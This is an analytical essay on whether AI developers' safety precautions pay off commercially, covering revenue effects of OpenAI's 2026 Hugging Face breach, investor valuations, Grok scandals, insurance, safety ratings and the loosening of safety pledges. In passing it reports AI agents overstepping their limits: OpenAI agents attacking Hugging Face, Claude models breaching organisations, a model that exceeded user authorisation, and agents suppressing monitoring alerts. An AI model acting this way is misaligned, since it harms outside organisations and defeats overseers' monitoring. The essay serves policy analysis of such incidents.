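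Calculating what the breach cost OpenAI requires knowing how much it would have sold without it. If revenue would have grown by 60% in the quarter without the breach, instead of 50%, the breach cost OpenAI about $700 million in sales, and the published figures would still show its best quarter ever.

Other changes in the same months could easily have hidden a loss of that size. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and told investors that growth sped up afterwards, according to The Paypers. OpenAI also cut the prices of its cheaper models. The breach may have helped sales a little by showing what OpenAI's models could do, though there is no direct evidence.

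Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the same quarter, but it isn't a useful comparison either, because its models had also broken into outside systems and its customers had other complaints. The company with the larger breach grew faster, but that doesn't show that the breach helped it.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources largely blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also points to strong new models from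 Google and Amazon.

GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the flat revenue, because OpenAI released it on November 17, two weeks before the flat period ended. Unless revenue rose in October and then fell back, something else kept it from growing for the first six weeks. One possible cause is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which left OpenAI without the flagship release it had planned for October. Sales had jumped after the last big release, so missing one could plausibly have cost OpenAI a lot of revenue.

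If that is right, safety problems did reduce OpenAI's revenue, but by delaying a product rather than by angering customers. The cost would also be hard to classify. The lost sales result partly from caution, because OpenAI cancelled the model after it failed safety tests. But the model failed because it overstepped what users had authorised, and a developer that had done more to prevent this during training might have had a model to sell.

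### What investors did

OpenAI's investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. In November, four months after the breach, they put in a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The valuation was 47% higher than in March, but OpenAI had first wanted at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. In early December it was still struggling to complete the round, according to Forlini, and it has put off its own share sale until 2027.

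Even if the breach had caused the whole cut in valuation, it would not have made raising money much more expensive. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI must sell about 1.6% of itself at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The breach therefore added at most about $2 billion to the cost of raising the money, less than the $4 billion needed in the earlier example to make a $200 million precaution worthwhile.

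Nairametrics instead attributes the smaller target to investors' worries about how much the industry is spending on data centres. Anthropic's experience fits that explanation. Prospective buyers of its shares valued the company at as much as $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares. Investor sentiment seems to have changed both valuations by more than any plausible penalty for an incident would.

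Anthropic's listing will make such penalties easier to measure. In an *event study*, economists compare how a company's shares moved when news came out with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. If they fell 4% on a day when the market fell 1% and news of an incident came out, economists would attribute the other 2.5 points to the incident. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $37.5 billion.

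The method requires an incident whose timing the market did not expect, and preferably many of them, because a share price can move on a single day for several reasons. Nobody can use it on the incidents of July 2026, because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly and Anthropic's had not yet begun to trade when it disclosed its breaches that summer.

### Grok's scandals

xAI's Grok had more visible failures than any other leading chatbot, and customers could see these for themselves. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, the social network that xAI owned. Less than a week later the US Department of Defense announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic. At the start of 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and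 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot for a time.

Investors kept funding xAI. In February 2026 the Saudi company Humain put in $3 billion as part of a $20 billion round, according to Nairametrics, and xAI then became part of SpaceX. But some investors may have agreed their terms before the worst publicity. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, can also raise money for it when other start-ups could not, so its survival is weak evidence of what the same scandals would do to a company without such an owner.

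The scandals may have kept some businesses from becoming xAI customers. If a bank considered Grok for its customer service but chose Claude, the loss would not appear in anyone's accounts. Outsiders can't see this lost revenue, but it could be large in a market where businesses provide most of the growth.

### Whether the blame falls on the developer or the industry

A developer has much less reason to be careful if customers would blame the whole industry for an incident it caused. Suppose customers respond to an incident by cancelling $10 billion of purchases. If they blame the developer responsible and move to its rivals, it loses the full $10 billion. If they lose confidence in AI generally and every company loses sales in proportion to its size, the developer that caused the incident loses only $2.5 billion if it has a quarter of the market, and its careful rivals lose the rest.

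So far governments have mostly blamed OpenAI. It is the only developer that California has sued over escaped agents, and the senators and the 15 states addressed their questions to it. OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has some grounds for saying this, because Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

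The cases differ, though, in scale and in who discovered them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, while Anthropic found its incidents itself. California also complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If these differences explain why the state sued only OpenAI, the penalty does favour developers that monitor their models well.

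However, the lawsuit also punishes disclosure, because California draws partly on what OpenAI has published about itself, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that looks hard for problems and publishes what it finds gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while one that never looks may seem safer until an outsider finds the problem. Unless courts count voluntary disclosure in a company's favour, lawsuits could lead developers to look less hard for problems.

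Customers and investors also seem to distinguish between companies. On December 4, the day OpenAI's flat revenue was reported, shares in the data centre company CoreWeave fell 12%, while Anthropic's were roughly flat. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Because the news was about sales, these price changes can't show how investors would react to a disaster, but they suggest that OpenAI's troubles hurt its suppliers more than its main rival.

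A much worse incident might also harm other developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The partial meltdown made Americans more hostile to nuclear power, including plants run by other companies. Preventing such an accident is a collective action problem, because each developer pays the full cost of its own precautions while its rivals share the benefit.

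### Cruise and Waymo

After one self-driving car accident, the developer responsible bore almost all of the business consequences. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

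Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits in San Francisco and expanded to other cities. The market selected against recklessness in this case, since passengers went to the more trusted company after the less trusted one left.

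The accident probably wasn't the only reason General Motors stopped funding Cruise. The company said the business would take a lot of time and money to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Cruise was expensive and behind Waymo, and an accident gives a parent company a good moment to stop paying for a project that is already losing. Similarly, Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

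California could stop Cruise within weeks, without stopping Waymo, because a driverless taxi can't legally carry passengers there without a permit. Training an AI model requires no comparable permit, so the state had to ask a court to restrain OpenAI. It did so four months after the breach, and in the meantime OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause.

### What a developer cannot lose

A developer's owners, like its customers, can't lose more than their company is worth, which puts an upper limit on any penalty. If an accident does damage D with probability p, society's expected loss is p × D. If the company is worth V, its owners' expected loss is at most

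p × min(D, V)

If a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, a precaution that lowers its chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society. It is worth at most $1.25 billion to the owners of OpenAI, at its latest valuation, and at most $20 million to the owners of a developer worth $20 billion.

Economists call a company *judgment-proof* when it has too little money to pay for the harm it might do. On this view, market leaders have the most reason to avoid a catastrophe and the smallest developers have the least. Growth should therefore make a company more careful about very large accidents, all else equal. This is somewhat reassuring about the leadership claim but not the pace claim, because a small developer with little to lose can still pressure a large one to move faster.

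Victims would also collect far less than V. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but it has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. After a catastrophe, its shares would be worth much less, and its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever remained.

The limit could be lower still if the owners expect a government rescue, which would weaken their incentive to take care. Trout calls this effect *charity hazard*. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so its collapse would hurt companies that governments might not want to see fail. Trout also thinks founders in a young industry tend to be too optimistic. A founder who estimates the chance of disaster at a tenth of its true value will spend too little on preventing it, however much the company has to lose.

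### Whether insurance could make caution pay

Insurance could make developers more careful or less. An insured developer has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, which economists call *moral hazard*. But the insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has reason to prevent them. It can inspect developers' work, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover those that skip basic precautions, and leave developers to pay the first part of any loss. Trout asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

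The cost of an AI incident to its developer depends on whom it hurts. A seller whose product injures its own customers already risks losing them to competitors, so insurance adds little in those cases. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because markets do little to prevent them and people are worst at judging them.

The Hugging Face breach fits Trout's distinction well. The agents attacked another company rather than OpenAI's customers, who went on to spend more. GPT-6.2, by contrast, disappointed some of OpenAI's users, and within three weeks of its release the Wall Street Journal's sources were largely blaming it for OpenAI's weak sales.

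Insurance could turn a small chance of a huge loss into a regular expense. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a claim at 0.5% a year. The premium would have to be at least $500 million a year. If the developer halved the risk by containing its agents better, it would save $250 million a year, even if no accident ever happened. Managers who ignore a small chance of ruin would probably notice a saving of that size.

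The market for insuring against catastrophic AI incidents barely exists yet. In its share sale documents, Anthropic warned that such an incident might be more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also told investors that its contracts and insurance might not protect it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these documents, but insurers have little history from which to price this risk.

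Trout doesn't expect developers to solve the problem voluntarily. He proposes a law that would make them buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a *mutual*, a specialised insurer that they own together. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so careful developers would have a financial reason to watch careless ones. He would also stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from such a law, although he says it did not fund the research.

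A mutual insurer still couldn't cover the losses from the worst disasters. If it covered losses up to $100 billion, it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident than a $100 billion one. The leading developers are already worth more than $100 billion, so insurance would add little to what their owners stand to lose. Inspections and yearly premiums could influence them more. For a developer worth $20 billion, a requirement to carry $100 billion of cover would multiply the amount at stake by five, but the premium of $500 million a year might be more than the company could pay.

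## Whether the less cautious developers have done better

If skipping precautions helps AI developers get ahead and is only lightly punished, the least cautious ones should be leading by now. Testing this requires a measure of how careful each company is, and two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, have each published one.

### How outsiders rate caution

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (planning for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves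 how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

SaferAI's rating, published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is narrower because it covers only the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". No company scored well, and one that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would still reach only 51%.

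The table shows both ratings and the share of days each developer ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026. Z.ai is the second Chinese developer in the table because the Future of Life Institute did not rate Moonshot.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI | Days in first place on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 15% |
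| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 5% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 0% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | No framework | 0% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No framework | 0% |

The two ratings are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for one of the six areas. They still disagree in places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework sets out explicit threat scenarios, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The institute, which also counts research and testing, puts Google well ahead.

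Among AI developers whose revenue can be compared, those with higher safety ratings earn more. Anthropic has the highest rating and earns more than OpenAI, which has the second highest, and China's leading AI companies earn far less than either. Google, Meta and xAI can't be compared this way because they sell AI as part of much larger businesses.

### The correlation, worked out by hand

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is +1 when they match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the leadership claim is right, the correlation should be negative, because the developers with the worst ratings should lead most often.

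The calculation starts by ranking the developers by safety rating and by time in first place. The four that never led tie for ranks 4 to 7, so each gets the average, 5.5. The next step is to square the difference between each developer's two ranks.

| Developer | Rank by safety rating | Rank by time in first place | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
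| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| xAI | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 7. With n developers, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 42/336 = 0.875

A small correction for the four-way tie lowers the correlation to 0.87. The tie leaves out differences in capability among the four developers that never led. If their capabilities ranked in the same order as their safety ratings, the correlation would be 0.96, and if they ranked in the opposite order, it would be 0.61. With SaferAI's scores for the five American developers, the correlation is about 0.7.

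The developers with better safety ratings have led, which is the opposite of what the leadership claim predicts. But seven cases establish very little. A correlation from seven cases has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the lower end of the range falls short of that. A different result for one developer could also change the correlation substantially. If DeepSeek had held first place the longest, it would be 0.18.

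The timing is also a problem, because companies spent almost all of their time in first place before the rating came out. The institute's previous edition, from winter 2025, helps a little. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other four companies a D. Anthropic and OpenAI have each led since, but they were also the most likely leaders for other reasons.

### Why careful companies might lead without caution helping them

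Rich companies can afford more precautions, so a high safety rating may be a result of success. Ranking the five American developers by compute at the end of 2025, instead of by safety rating, gives the same correlation with time in first place, 0.87, so these data can't separate the two explanations. Wealth doesn't fully explain the ratings, though, because Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and its safety score is half of Anthropic's.

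More dangerous models also call for more precautions, so a developer a year behind has less to guard against. Anthropic (2026), in a post about its safety policy, explains that it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models were below the level that required them. Governments also restrict leaders in ways that followers escape. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its strongest model to foreigners in June 2026 on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June.

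Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so by June 2026 the best of them had probably reached the general level that Anthropic's models had in May 2025. Experts still gave both Z.ai and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, so the lag does not fully explain their low grades.

Another problem is that both ratings reward disclosure. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, did not return the institute's questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is arguably more a political position than a precaution. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify companies' claims. Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the method doesn't suit its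 open models.

A rough check on this is to drop the information-sharing area. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.0, Z.ai 0.5, xAI 0.3 and DeepSeek 0.1, which leaves the order unchanged. But the other areas also depend on what companies publish, so a careful company that is secretive would still score badly.

Ratings may also miss what a company does under pressure. The experts named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment in the edition published in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The evidence included OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand, but the grade didn't reflect how much that gap would matter.

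The institute picks its companies mainly from a leaderboard of capable models, so it leaves out those that failed early. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a safety framework around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and never published one. Two of them, Inflection AI and 01.AI, are no longer among the leading developers, though they may simply have run short of money. If careless companies fail more often, leaving out the failures makes carelessness seem less risky for a company than it is. But careful companies that fell behind are also missing, which makes caution seem less of a competitive disadvantage than it is.

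### What happened when companies changed

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Over roughly the same period, Meta released Muse Spark, which brought it close to the frontier, and xAI began renting large numbers of its chips to Anthropic. Neither case fits the idea that loosening precautions helps a company advance. Small changes in rank mean little, though, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert, and xAI skipped the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition.

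xAI offers a more specific example. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft safety framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of cyber skills. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), though it had committed to sharing such results. These are about as clear as cases of loosened precautions get. Grok 4 had the largest known training run behind it and still didn't reach first place.

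### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic, the company with the best rating, made the most important written change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The pause didn't depend on what anyone else did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

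Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to match the industry-wide recommendations, or a rival's standard, only in certain situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its significant lead.
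- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will at least match their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

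These promises don't cover the popular argument's scenario, in which a less careful rival is close behind. The promise for a company in the lead will seldom apply while leads last weeks or a few months. It resembles the leader's best strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which is to take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The promise for an industry of careful rivals no longer applies if even one close competitor is careless. Suppose each close competitor independently has an 80% chance of showing that it has contained the risk. The chance that all of them do so is 64% with two competitors and 33% with five. As more companies reach the frontier, Anthropic is therefore less likely to be obliged to delay.

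Competition was only one of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change. Its tests had become ambiguous, because its models passed most quick checks of dangerous biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that they made weapons much easier to build. Governments had done little. Some protections it might later need were probably beyond any single company, such as security against the most capable states, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

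OpenAI had taken a smaller step in the same direction in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. The clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI has made such an adjustment.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened earlier promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had set up a durable alternative. These four companies are the best rated, and some of them cited competitors. This is the strongest evidence so far for the claim that competition loosens everyone's precautions.

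That is evidence about promises, though, and practice did not change in step with them. After loosening their written commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in the summer of 2026, mainly because of incidents. Anthropic also kept working towards the softer public goals that replaced its old pledge. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards as well as the outside researchers it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Companies find it easier to meet goals that they set themselves and can revise, so one early finish is weak evidence of how they would behave if a goal became expensive.

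Dropping the pledge didn't give Anthropic its commercial lead either. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, and the old pledge was in force for almost two of those months. The company also says it had met the old policy's strictest active requirements at reasonable cost, so the pledge can't have been holding it back much. Dropping it gave Anthropic the freedom to continue development later, when the precautions might cost far more.

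### The calls to pace development

In mid-2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three statements made support conditional on other well-resourced companies, in several countries including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

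In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination within the industry and between governments. He also said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, even if no other developer did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that month. Such evaluators can find problems and may make them harder to hide. Neither man promised that his company would unilaterally train or release models more slowly.

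Anthropic went further on 30 November. It postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei wrote that holding models back, internally and commercially, had caused "costly delays".

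The waiting period currently delays research only slightly. If a new model makes research about 30% faster, as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies for a gain of three ECI points, going without it for two weeks sets research back by a little over three days of work at the faster pace.

OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 mostly followed a breach, an escape or a failed test, but by Amodei's account Anthropic's November delay did not. Anthropic also had a rival level with it on the index, so a strict version of the competition claim, in which close rivals always push a leader to become less cautious, can't explain the delay. However, the delay is only a few weeks old, and Anthropic could end it if a competitor pulled ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the speed of research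 by mid-January 2027. Whether that framework makes Anthropic's pace depend on its rivals will be more informative than the delay.

### Whether laggards set the pace

Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy to prepare for a danger it expected, so the change isn't evidence that careless followers had already forced it to act.

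The best evidence for the pace claim is probably from January 2025. DeepSeek, now among the worst-rated developers, had just released its R1 reasoning model at a fraction of the usual cost, and Altman responded on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This fits the claim that a lower-rated follower can push a leader to release sooner. But a company can release sooner without testing less, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's response to DeepSeek is why it gave some of o3's testers less than a week that spring.

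Other episodes suggest the opposite. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model again in July 2025, even though Moonshot released one that same week. OpenAI also chose a smaller training run for GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks one reason was that Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Leading developers seem to respond mostly to each other, and they have similar safety ratings. A few episodes can't settle the question, since companies rarely explain their release dates.

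### Whether restraint alone would hand the lead to others

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone doesn't make the world safer. Less careful developers would take the lead, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and its influence over rivals and governments. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

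Critics think this is how a race works. One of the institute's experts judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company is careful only when the others are, the industry can settle into a state where everyone takes precautions or one where nobody does, and in either state each company can describe its choice as a reasonable response to the rest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any developer's promises. He thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but isn't wrong.

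Whether restraint loses a company the lead depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's old pledge could in principle have required it to stop until it had protections that no company can build alone. With rivals weeks or a few months behind, it would certainly have lost its lead during an open-ended stop. The risk of losing the lead is a strong reason to avoid a stop like that, but a much weaker reason to avoid delays of a few weeks. OpenAI could probably have released every model six weeks late and still led on most days. A company could therefore promise to spend a fixed number of weeks testing before each release, whatever its rivals do, and expect to stay near the front.

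A developer also may not need to be first to have influence. Zvi points out that Amodei admits a company can lead by example from second place, and adds that this weakens the case for racing to set an example. If a close second is enough, a developer that shows restraint loses only the revenue and staff that first place would have brought. Anthropic surged in early 2026 while OpenAI held first place, so those losses may be smaller than the companies fear.
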